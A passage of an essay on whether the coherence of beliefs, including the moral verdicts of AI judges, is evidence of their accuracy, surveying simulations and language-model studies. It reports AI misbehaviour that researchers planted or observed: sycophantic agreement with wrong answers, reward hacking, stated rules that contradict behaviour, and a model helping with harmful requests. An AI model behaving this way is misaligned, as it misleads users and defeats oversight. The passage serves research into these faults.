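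Trpin and Justin built a computer simulation to find out when this kind of filtering helps. The simulated world contains four events: the sky is cloudy, it rains, a sprinkler is on, and the grass is wet. Some of these affect others. For example, rain has a probability of 0.8 if the sky is cloudy and 0.2 if it isn't. Simulated inquirers know which events affect which, but have to learn the probabilities:

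1. Each inquirer starts with estimates that differ from the true probabilities by up to a fixed amount, from 0.05 to 0.4.
2. In each round, the inquirer observes 100 states of the world and works out the new estimates that best fit the evidence.
3. Ordinary inquirers always accept the new estimates.
4. Filtering inquirers find the combination of events that is most probable on the new estimates and calculate its coherence. They accept the new estimates only if this is at least as high as the coherence of the combination that was most probable before.
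5. After 50 rounds, the program measures how far each inquirer's estimates are from the true probabilities. (It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the estimates are perfect.)

Trpin and Justin ran each combination of settings 30 times and used three coherence measures: Shogenji's, the overlap measure, and Hartmann and Trpin's own. The results were very similar across measures. The researchers also gave the inquirers two kinds of bad evidence. Random noise reversed the truth value of a certain share of the observed facts. Systematically misleading evidence came from a second, biased world, much as a sprinkler company might publish studies that play down the effect of rain on grass.

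The table shows how much closer to the truth the filtering inquirers ended up than the ordinary ones. A negative number means filtering made inquirers less accurate.

| Share of bad evidence | Random noise, good starting estimates | Random noise, poor starting estimates | Misleading evidence, good starting estimates | Misleading evidence, poor starting estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.59 | +0.12 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
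| 15% | +0.24 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 5% | +0.02 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.08 |

(Good starting estimates are within 0.05 of the truth, and poor ones are within 0.4.)

Filtering helped a great deal when the evidence contained heavy random noise and the inquirers started close to the truth. It did harm when the evidence was mostly sound and they started far from the truth, because they rejected corrections they needed. When some of the evidence was systematically misleading, filtering never helped on average, and in the worst case it reduced accuracy by 0.14. The pattern was the same after 500 rounds and in a larger world of eight events, where the gains and losses were bigger.

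Filtering helped mainly because inquirers changed their estimates less often, which protected already good estimates from noise. An inquirer who began near the truth and ignored all evidence would have had much of the same protection. In one run with misleading evidence, an ordinary inquirer moved steadily towards the truth while a filtering inquirer moved away from it, apparently because the filter admitted the biased evidence and rejected the sound evidence.

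Justin and Trpin suggest in *Coherence-Based Evidence Filtering* that random errors might occasionally make a false picture look more coherent by accident, while a biased source can present the same false picture repeatedly. If that picture is more coherent than the truth, an inquirer who filters evidence by coherence will come to prefer it. This can't be the whole explanation, because filtering still did harm in the larger study, where they deliberately made the biased world's most probable state less coherent than the real one.

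When a false picture is more coherent than the true one, people can keep believing it even after their evidence becomes accurate. In their study of echo chambers, Justin and Trpin simulated groups of ten people who shared evidence. At first, all the evidence came from a biased source. The biased share then fell by one percentage point per round, so all new evidence was accurate after round 100. By round 300, the ordinary members had reliably formed accurate beliefs, but the filtering members were still far from the truth and had barely moved since round 100, because they had stopped accepting evidence from their only honest source. Justin and Trpin have not yet tested whether people would also keep their false beliefs if the false source were the less coherent one, and they warn that such a simple model shows only how an echo chamber could arise.

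Other simulations give mixed results. In *Tracking the truth by selecting good data*, inquirers receive several noisy signals at a time and keep the ones that fit together best. They get worse at finding the truth as the signals become noisier, whichever coherence measure they use. This is compatible with Trpin and Justin's results, because a filter can become less reliable as noise increases and still be better than believing everything. Justin and Trpin also describe a model in which people with limited memories exchange reasons for and against a claim. When their memories are full, they forget a reason that goes against their overall view. Although this is a sensible way for each person to manage memory, the group splits into lasting camps.

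### Is moral error random or systematic?

A person who dismisses a moral intuition because it conflicts with her principles is filtering evidence in much the same way. Whether she should do this depends on the kind of mistakes she makes. Some moral mistakes are random, as when someone is tired, misreads a case or hears it in a confusing order. Others are systematic, because self-interest, upbringing or natural selection pushes many of a person's judgments in the same direction.

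Suppose Rosa judges 200 cases, twenty on each of ten topics, and within each topic the same answer is right in every case. On some topics she gives the right answer in sixteen of the twenty cases. On the others she has learned the wrong answer and gives the right one in only four. She then makes her verdicts on each topic consistent by applying the answer she gave more often to every case.

| Topics on which Rosa leans the right way | Correct verdicts before | Correct verdicts after |
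|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 136 (68%) | 160 (80%) |
| 5 of 10 | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
| 3 of 10 | 76 (38%) | 60 (30%) |

Becoming consistent makes Rosa more accurate overall if she leans the right way on more than half of the topics, and less accurate if she does so on fewer than half. Even when she gains overall, she becomes less accurate on the topics where she leans the wrong way. She gives up the few correct verdicts she had on those topics, and these exceptions might have led her to question her usual view.

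Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn has one of these exceptions. He has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is a kind of theft, and he feels guilty for helping his friend Jim. But when he has the chance to hand Jim over, he can't bring himself to do it. The easiest way for Huck to make his moral beliefs consistent would be to dismiss his sympathy for Jim as a weakness, but he would then lose his best moral evidence. His sympathy conflicts with nearly everything he has learned about slavery.

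Nobody knows how much moral error is random and how much is systematic, because measuring this would require an independent list of right answers. Random error can, however, make a person's answers inconsistent. If Rosa considers 100 moral questions twice, in different words, and changes her answer to twenty of them, at least twenty of her 200 answers are wrong. Systematic error may not cause any inconsistency in one person's beliefs. If Rosa gives the same answers both times, they could all be right or all be wrong. Disagreements between people are more likely to reveal systematic error. If Maria and Victor are each consistent but disagree about every privacy case they consider, at least one of them must be making the same mistake repeatedly.

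Trpin and Justin (2025), in *Coherence and Reflective Luck*, apply their results to people who rely on reflection to protect them from error. They conclude that the outcome depends partly on "armchair luck", meaning how close a person's beliefs were to the truth to begin with. A person whose beliefs start far from the truth can make them stable without making them any more accurate. For example, Caligula's outlook would be very stable if he dismissed any pity he felt as a lapse.

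Contradictions are more useful when people investigate them than when people just remove them. Physicists doubted the neutrino result because it did not fit accepted physics, but they also looked for the fault and found the loose cable. Rosa could likewise ask why she thinks she need not help distant strangers, and whether she would still think so if she were one of them. She has no experiment to settle the matter, but she might learn which of her three beliefs she holds for the worst reasons.

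## Are more consistent AI systems more accurate where the answers can be checked?

Nobody can count how many of Rosa's moral beliefs are true, because there is no agreed set of correct answers to moral questions. Answers about arithmetic can be checked, and so can answers about elections once the votes are counted. Researchers can ask an AI system many such questions, measure how well its answers fit together, and then count how many are right.

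A test of consistency has to compare answers to different but related questions, because a system can repeat the same mistake every time it is asked the same question. For example, it might always answer that 91 is a prime number. If it also answers that 7 times 13 is 91, at least one answer must be wrong, and we can know this without looking either up.

### Searching for truth inside a language model

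A language model learns to predict text, so it can pick up people's errors along with their knowledge. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model had learned about the truth even when its output was false. They studied activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They reasoned that the probability that a statement is true and the probability that its negation is true must add up to 1, and that few other features of the text would follow this rule.

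They used this rule to build a truth detector without giving it any correct answers:

1. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. They ran a language model on both statements and recorded the activations.
3. They subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from those of each "Yes" statement, and did the same for "No", so that the detector would not simply respond to the last word.
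4. They trained a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability of truth, to make a penalty as small as possible.

If the probe gives a probability of *y* to the "Yes" statement and *n* to the "No" statement, the penalty is:

penalty = [y − (1 − n)]² + [the smaller of y and n]²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second part is large when both probabilities are near 0.5. Without the second part, a probe that gave every statement a probability of 0.5 would receive no penalty.

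| Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" | Penalty for inconsistency | Penalty for indecision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same penalty, although they give opposite answers to the question about cats. So the method can sort statements into two groups, but the penalty doesn't show which group is true. Burns and colleagues labelled the groups both ways and reported the higher accuracy. They also suggested that statements joined by "and" could in principle show which group is true.

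Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, and correcting for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. Probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. This cut one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe was as accurate as before.

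A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the rule does not single out truth. Suppose the task is to tell whether film reviews are positive, and someone adds "banana" to a random half of the reviews and "shed" to the rest. A probe could give a probability of 1 to "positive" for every "banana" review and to "negative" for every "shed" review. The two probabilities for each review would add up to 1, and the smaller one would be 0, so the probe's penalty would be zero.

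The same is true of any other way of dividing the reviews in two. There are 2^n ways to answer *n* yes-or-no questions (over a million for twenty questions), and every one satisfies the rule perfectly. This is a simple case of the alternative systems objection. Further rules of logic would exclude many of these sets of answers, but could not exclude a false set that describes a possible world.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would produce them. To test whether it would, Farquhar and colleagues added the random words to real reviews. The probes' accuracy about the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many sorted the reviews perfectly by the last word. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of an invented expert called Alice, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.

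Standard clustering methods, which don't require consistency, gave similar results, so the rule about negation probably contributed little to the original success. The probes found whatever stood out most in the activations, which in the 2022 tests was often the right answer.

### Choosing the most coherent set of labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues asked for more than consistency. Their method labels a large number of claims "true" or "false" and searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

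score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well a language model can predict each label from all the others. To calculate it, the program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each label given the rest. This is close to C. I. Lewis's definition of coherence, which requires each belief to become more probable if the rest are true. Simple rules identify the contradictions, such as the rule that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

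Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the program starts with about eight random labels. It then picks a claim, gives it the label that the other labels make most probable, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels.

Wen and colleagues trained models on the labels that this search produced and tested them on new questions.

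| Task | Asking the model directly | Burns and colleagues' method | Most coherent labels | Labels from an answer key or from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (people) |

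These are impressive results for a method that sees no correct answers. Wen and colleagues at first doubted such good results, so they removed the answers from their files and reran the experiment, and one of them replicated it on a different model with separate code. The last task comes closest to ethics, but its answer key was the majority view of four human raters, so the 68% score measures agreement with people.

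Another task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The human volunteers never contradicted themselves but were right only 60% of the time, so their consistency was no sign of accuracy. The model trained on the most coherent labels was right about 80% of the time. Those labels had to be predictable from one another as well as consistent.

The model's earlier training may explain why coherence worked so well. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) points out that such methods use no labels during the search but are "semi-supervised" if we count that training. Before the search began, the model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it accurate about arithmetic and common misconceptions. Its predictions therefore already had some credibility, and the search could build on it, much as Lewis thought agreement builds on the credibility of witnesses.

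The method fails when the model has not learned to connect the labels with the right standard. Wen and colleagues pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, and asked which of two poems was better. The trained model did no better than guessing. The search may well have found a coherent standard of good poetry, but it had no way to find one based on whether a poem mentions the sun.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for more realistic failures. They tested several kinds of probe and a method similar to Wen and colleagues' that needs less compute. One test used political statements from a fact-checking website, chosen so that a statement's political leaning was unrelated to its accuracy. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, nearly every method gave answers that matched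 political leaning better than accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with liberal and conservative claims about what ought to be done. The methods assigned about as much confidence to the political claims as to the maths. Canavan and colleagues count this as overconfidence because they assume the political claims have no definite answers. A moral realist might think some of them do, but would still need a reason to trust the methods' confidence. The researchers warn that this kind of failure may go unnoticed if nobody has the right answers.

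In a follow-up study, *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) applied Wen and colleagues' method to values. They used it to infer how people in a given country or political party would answer survey questions, then showed a model the inferred answers as examples and asked it to predict further answers. Its predictions matched the surveys 71.7% of the time for countries and 81.9% for American political groups, about as often as when the examples came from the surveys.

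When Mahbub and colleagues replaced the examples with equally accurate but less coherent ones, accuracy fell by about eight percentage points. But the same search for coherence produced one set of values for Democrats and another for Republicans, and at most one of them can be right where they conflict.

### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Forecasts make a good test because a forecaster's probabilities can be inconsistent in many ways, and events eventually show how accurate they were. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) gave AI forecasters groups of logically related questions and checked their answers against ten rules. They measured each violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. For example, if a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning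 an election, a gambler can bet against both at those odds and make money whoever wins.

They then compared these violations with the forecasters' Brier scores. The table shows the correlations for five of the rules and for all ten together. A positive number means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, and 1 would be a perfect match.

| Rule | What it requires | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
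|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | P(A) is no higher than P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least as high as P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
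| All ten rules | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Following the negation rule, which Burns and colleagues had relied on, was a poor guide to accuracy on the news questions. Following the conditional rule was a much better guide. The conditional rule may be harder to satisfy without some understanding of how events depend on one another, whereas a forecaster can satisfy the negation rule by answering 50% every time.

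Some of the correlation arises because more capable models tend to do better at many kinds of tasks. Errors on a general knowledge exam also predicted forecasting errors, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency was a somewhat better predictor, but Paleka and colleagues had only a limited selection of forecasters to compare.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program asked a small model several related questions, then replaced its answers with the consistent answers that a gambler would use to bet against it. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program enforced, but they did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules. They warned that a system trained for consistency might learn to satisfy the checks without learning anything about the world.

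These forecasters are long out of date. According to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), the latest systems compete with expert human forecasters but still commonly break elementary rules of probability. Consistency and accuracy also remain correlated. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) ranked 15 models by the consistency of their one-day stock forecasts and again by accuracy, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.91. But accuracy varied much less than consistency. A gambler could make about 100 times as much profit from the least consistent model as from the most consistent, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

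In other studies, the correlation depends on which systems are compared. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models gave the same answer when a question was reworded, so a model that repeated the same wrong answer counted as consistent. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.79 among larger models but −0.51 among smaller ones, where the more consistent models tended to be less accurate. *JevBench* (2026) checked 21 models against 50 laws of probability and choice. A program that ignored the questions and treated every option as equally likely was more consistent than any of the models, although its accuracy was no better than chance.

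Accuracy may do more to produce consistency than the other way round. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study that trained models only on whether their forecasts came true. The models then broke fewer of Paleka and colleagues' consistency rules. We should expect this if better forecasts are closer to the true probabilities, which are consistent with one another.

Yuan and colleagues have since improved both accuracy and consistency. They took forecasts from GPT-5.1 and added related questions, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% or at least 5%. They then trained a second model to read all the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise the forecasts. The training rewarded accuracy on past questions as well as consistency. The next table compares the result with simpler methods. The last column covers sets of outcomes of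 which exactly one must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 1.

| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods both removed every violation. Moving to the nearest consistent probabilities, the kind of change that the accuracy-dominance theorem supports, made the forecasts slightly more accurate. But the untrained model's revisions made them less accurate, presumably because it changed the wrong forecasts, as Rosa might if she reversed the wrong belief.

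Averaging ten forecasts improved accuracy and consistency without enforcing any rule, probably by cancelling out random errors. The best method left some violations in place. It relied heavily on the reasoning behind the forecasts, and when Yuan and colleagues removed that reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score fell to 2.7%. It also learned from thousands of past forecasts with known outcomes, and ethics has no equivalent.

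### Consistency across moral questions

Consistency checks can find mistakes that an answer key misses. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models 350 questions and logically equivalent versions of each. GPT-5.4 and a smaller GPT-5.4 model both answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly. But GPT-5.4 answered consistently across all versions for 87% of the questions, and the smaller model for only 60%. Researchers can use the same checks when they have no answer key, which is why they have begun to test moral consistency.

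Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, told three fairly small models which moral theory to follow: deontology (judging acts by rules), utilitarianism (judging acts by their effects on well-being) or virtue ethics (focusing on the character of the person acting). Each model answered three versions of the same dilemma. Nokhiz and colleagues translated the answers into formal logic, with help from another AI system and human annotators, and looked for contradictions between each pair.

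The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the dilemma. Some of these contradictions may not be mistakes, because the versions raised slightly different moral issues. But a high rate is good evidence that a model isn't reliably applying the theory. Consistency would be much weaker evidence that the model's verdicts are right, since a model that applied utilitarianism perfectly would be accurate only if utilitarianism were true.

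*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested nine leading models on three simulated dilemmas in which the model had to act. In one kind of test, the harm grew step by step while everything else stayed the same, and the model's choices were supposed to shift steadily in response. Changing the setting for how random a model's output is could move the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points, so anyone comparing two systems needs to know how each was set up. A test that requires only a steady shift can also miss some bad judges, since even Caligula would pass if he became steadily more eager as the harm increased.

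In the most detailed of these studies, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether five models had a stable ranking of moral wrongs. The models saw two short stories at a time and chose the worse act. Suppose a model picks cruelty as worse than disloyalty, disloyalty as worse than desecrating a grave, and desecrating a grave as worse than cruelty. No ranking fits all three choices, so at least one of them is wrong. (This assumes that "worse than" carries over from one pair to the next, which is one of the formal intuitions that Huemer trusts most.)

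Each model judged 12 sets of stories. In 36 of the 60 sets of choices, the options the model was more likely to pick all fitted a single ranking. The model followed a ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets of choices. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the two stories, the ranking or the violations changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. They didn't let the models reason before choosing, and the models might do better if they could.

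When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, much like the ranking most people give. But for three of those four models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. A hospital that looked only at average verdicts could therefore attribute to a system a moral outlook that the system didn't apply in any group of cases.

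Wasson and colleagues say that a consistent ranking is necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values. It is also far from sufficient for accuracy. Their seven kinds of wrong can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and all of them pass the consistency test, so if one ranking is correct, its exact reverse passes too.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, came closer to comparing moral consistency with an answer key. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, they trained a small model to write moral arguments and rewarded the ones the model itself rated as better. When they swapped the order of the options, the model changed its verdict on 14.3% of difficult dilemmas before training and 6.6% after.

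The model did not become more consistent in every way. When it was given each side's account of a quarrel in turn, it sided with whoever was telling the story 44.0% of the time, barely less than the earlier 45.3%. Its accuracy at choosing the accepted moral of a fable from five options fell slightly, from 56.5% to 53.4%. Of these moral tests, the fable test comes closest to having an answer key, but a fable's accepted moral is only the lesson that readers take from the story, and that lesson could be false.

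## May a moral realist treat a more consistent AI judge as more accurate?

The hospital has two AI systems and no answer key, and it knows only that one system's moral verdicts fit together better than the other's. A moral realist who advises the hospital to trust the more consistent system needs four premises:

1. Before anyone compares the verdicts, a single verdict from one system is as credible as a single verdict from the other.
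2. Each system's verdicts come from sufficiently independent sources.
3. The two systems have answered equally demanding questions.
4. Both systems err at random more than they err systematically.

If all four are true, the more consistent system is probably the more accurate one, though there will be exceptions like Alice and Ken. Much depends on the premise about random error. Suppose the staff ask each yes-or-no question twice, in different words. A system that errs at random 5% of the time will contradict itself on 9.5% of the questions, and one that errs 20% of the time will do so on 32%. If all errors were random, the staff could work out how accurate each system was by counting contradictions. But systematic errors may cause no contradictions, as with Rosa.

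### Ten cases of prying

Suppose that in each of ten cases someone secretly reads another person's private papers, and that this is wrong every time. The victim finds out in only six of the cases. An AI judge applies the principle that prying is wrong only if the victim finds out. It condemns those six acts and allows the other four, so it is perfectly consistent but mistaken about four cases.

Another judge condemns eight of the acts. It condemns a husband for reading his wife's letters but allows a wife to read her husband's, and condemns a nurse for looking up a neighbour's medical records but allows a doctor to do the same. If sex and profession make no moral difference here, each pair of verdicts is inconsistent and contains a mistake, but the judge is wrong on only two cases.

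Counting contradictions would reveal both of the inconsistent judge's errors and none of the consistent judge's four.

Real systems can also be consistent by ignoring differences that matter. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes an experiment in which users asked AI models for help getting round a rule. Some of the rules were unjust or absurd, and helping would have harmed nobody. In other cases the models clearly ought to have refused. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions, while xAI's Grok was willing to help with the harmless requests and many of the harmful ones. A policy of always upholding the rule would account for most of GPT's answers, and a policy of always helping the user would account for most of Grok's. Claude and Gemini drew more distinctions between the cases, which gave them more opportunities to contradict themselves.

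### Do the premises hold for language models?

The hospital can't assume that single verdicts from its two systems are equally credible. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found that coherence does not always increase with a model's size. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 options, with each version a little better than the last, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose an option as the option improves. When the models reasoned before answering, GPT-5.4 Mini passed this test in 74% of comparisons, but the larger GPT-5.4 passed in only 59%. If the larger model is better at noticing what matters in a case, choosing the more coherent model would mean choosing the less credible one.

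Independence is an even bigger problem. All of a language model's verdicts come from one body of training data and one training process, so they resemble the opinions of pupils who had the same teacher. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula to estimate how much information we lose when errors tend to occur together:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between errors]

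By this formula, 300 verdicts whose errors had an average correlation of just 0.1 would be worth about ten independent verdicts.

Consulting AI judges from different companies helps less than we might expect. Hossain and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI which of two replies was better, using 400 pairs with trusted answers. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a data set made for safety research, the majority verdict was right 68% of the time, while the individual judges averaged 71%.

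Better models may be less independent of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. This agreement tended to be higher among more accurate models.

The hospital gave both systems the same cases, but these may have been easier for one system if its training data included many of them. The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports that the philosopher Joshua May and his co-authors are concerned that language models have already learned the moral test questions experts have devised and the published commentary on them. A model could answer such questions consistently from memory and do much worse on new ones. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a model can also answer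 from several incompatible moral standpoints, so a test that always phrases its questions the same way might bring out only one of them. A system can also avoid contradictions by answering "it depends" every time, so a fair comparison must require definite verdicts.

Finally, language models make many systematic errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which small models estimated quantities. Each model's repeated answers to a question scattered almost independently around that model's average, so averaging them removed the random error. But different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. On three of the four sets of questions, pooling 14 or 15 models hardly reduced the bias, whereas it would have cut the bias to about a quarter if the models' biases had been unrelated.

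Training data can also cause systematic moral errors. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a Classical Chinese language model that was trained only on pre-modern works and reproduces their outlook, including views about gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy that are offensive today. A judge built from it might rank people by birth in every case, and further training on the same books would probably make it do so more reliably. Modern writing presumably contains moral mistakes too, perhaps including some that come from natural selection, as Street suspects. We may be unable to recognise these mistakes because we make them ourselves.

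Current AI models also seem to have consistent moral tendencies that conflict with one another. The Decoder's *Same prompt different morals how frontier AI models diverge on ethical dilemmas* reports that people see Claude as conscientious, Grok as obedient and GPT as pragmatic. When these tendencies lead to incompatible verdicts, at least one model must be systematically wrong, as with Maria and Victor.

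### Training a judge to be consistent

Consistency becomes weaker evidence of accuracy when developers train for it. Suppose half of all AI judges are accurate. Suppose also that, before this training, an accurate judge has a 0.8 chance of passing a consistency test and an inaccurate one has a 0.4 chance. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a judge that passes has a 0.67 probability of being accurate. If training then gives every judge a 0.95 chance of passing, the ratio falls to 1, and a judge that passes has a 0.5 probability of being accurate, the same as before the test.

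| | Chance of passing if accurate | Chance of passing if inaccurate | Probability that a judge is accurate if it passes | Probability that a judge is accurate if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training for consistency | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Training that works equally well on all judges | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Training that works slightly less well on inaccurate judges | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

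In the last row, passing the consistency test is almost no evidence that a judge is accurate, but failing it is still a bad sign. The hospital could therefore still use the test to rule out a judge.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target (*Take Goodhart Seriously*, 2025). The calculation assumes that half of the judges are still accurate after training. If training for consistency also corrected many moral errors, the hospital should start with a probability higher than 0.50, but it would need other evidence of those corrections.

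In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose rewarding models for giving consistent answers, and they include moral consistency among the possible goals. They recommend also training on correct answers, because a model might otherwise find a trivial way to be consistent. But ethics has no answer key to train on. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that their test of coherence could become a training reward in future research.

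A model can also become consistent by changing the wrong thing. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method that trains a model's stated rules and its behaviour to match. If the model says it would refuse a request but then complies, training may either teach it to refuse or relax the rule to permit complying. Similarly, a judge that condemns all secret listening but lets employers secretly listen to their staff could become consistent by condemning the employers too or by relaxing its general rule. If Maria is right about privacy, only one of these changes corrects the judge's mistake, while the other extends it to more cases.

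Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave language models various faults and then tried seven kinds of consistency training on them. To produce one fault, they trained models on conversations in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model agreed. The models then also agreed with users who gave wrong answers. Depending on the method, consistency training reduced this fault in only 12–42% of runs, and more often made the fault worse. It was better at reducing reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The two most successful methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs.

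Africa and Mani explain that consistency training tends to weaken intermittent faults and strengthen stable ones. Part of the improvement came from retraining the models on their own answers. The researchers had planted the faults in the models, and the faults were not moral principles. But a false principle that a judge applies in every case is a very stable fault, so we should expect consistency training to preserve it.

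### The case for the consistent judge

Some philosophers have proposed AI advisers partly because a machine could be more consistent than a person. In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu describe a system that is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, like the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer. Unlike Firth's observer, it would take account of the user's principles and values and help the user reach reflective equilibrium. Many people could benefit from such advice, but unless the system's designers set limits, an adviser that worked from Caligula's values would help him torture people more systematically.

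A realist has better reasons to prefer a consistent judge. When two verdicts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so a hospital that acts on both will sometimes do wrong. Contradictory advice can also mislead people without their noticing. Nokhiz and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about dilemmas like the trolley problem. The advice changed people's moral judgments more than they realized.

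Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, doubts that all moral conflicts are signs of error. He agrees that consistency helps with ordinary facts. If several witnesses invent a story together, it will probably conflict with something the detective has established. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued similarly in support of language models that truths are connected and lies don't fit with them. But according to value pluralists, honesty and kindness are separate values that sometimes conflict, and no common scale exists for weighing them. Queloz argues that if the pluralists are right, someone who filters out moral conflicts will end up with a distorted picture of morality.

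A realist can accept much of this. Honesty may count in favour of telling a patient the truth while kindness counts against it, and those two claims are consistent. A fair test would penalise a judge only if it concluded that the doctor ought to tell one patient and ought not to tell another, when there was no relevant difference between them. But if morality is as untidy as pluralists think, the hospital should be a little suspicious of a judge whose verdicts all follow from a few principles, because it may have left some values out.

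Consistency also makes a judge easier to examine. Lazar points out that current models can easily justify either side of a moral problem, and argues that we can trust a coherent model's justifications more as a guide to what it will do. If the staff discover that one judge decides the prying cases only by whether the victim finds out, they can look for counterexamples to that principle. If they find one and correct the principle, they may fix all four errors at once. The other judge makes fewer errors, but the staff would have to find each one separately.

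AI systems can also compare far more cases than a person can. Three hundred cases form 44,850 pairs, and an AI could check every pair for apparent conflicts between verdicts. Lazar reports that models are better than people, including philosophers, at identifying the morally relevant features of short written cases, and that irrelevant details rarely distract them. He assesses whether a model's answers are well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range, because he thinks people in a liberal democracy will reasonably disagree about deep moral questions. He does not conclude that the models' verdicts are true.

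Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) argue in *Artificial moral experts* that some AI assistants could qualify as moral experts. *Scientific American* describes a study in which 900 people rated moral advice from GPT-4o as more moral and trustworthy than the advice in a *New York Times* ethics column. This shows that people find the advice convincing, not that it is correct. People who share a model's mistaken moral belief would probably rate its defence of that belief highly.

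Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that AI systems will probably get closer than people to the right answers to important moral questions, even if they don't find them. People have worked out some difficult philosophical truths even though evolution did not select them for doing so, and we could build AI systems for that purpose. But Bentham's Bulldog also admits that if a system starts from the wrong intuitions, careful reflection might only make its beliefs more coherent without correcting them. A realist therefore needs some way to test those intuitions.

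### What could restore the inference?

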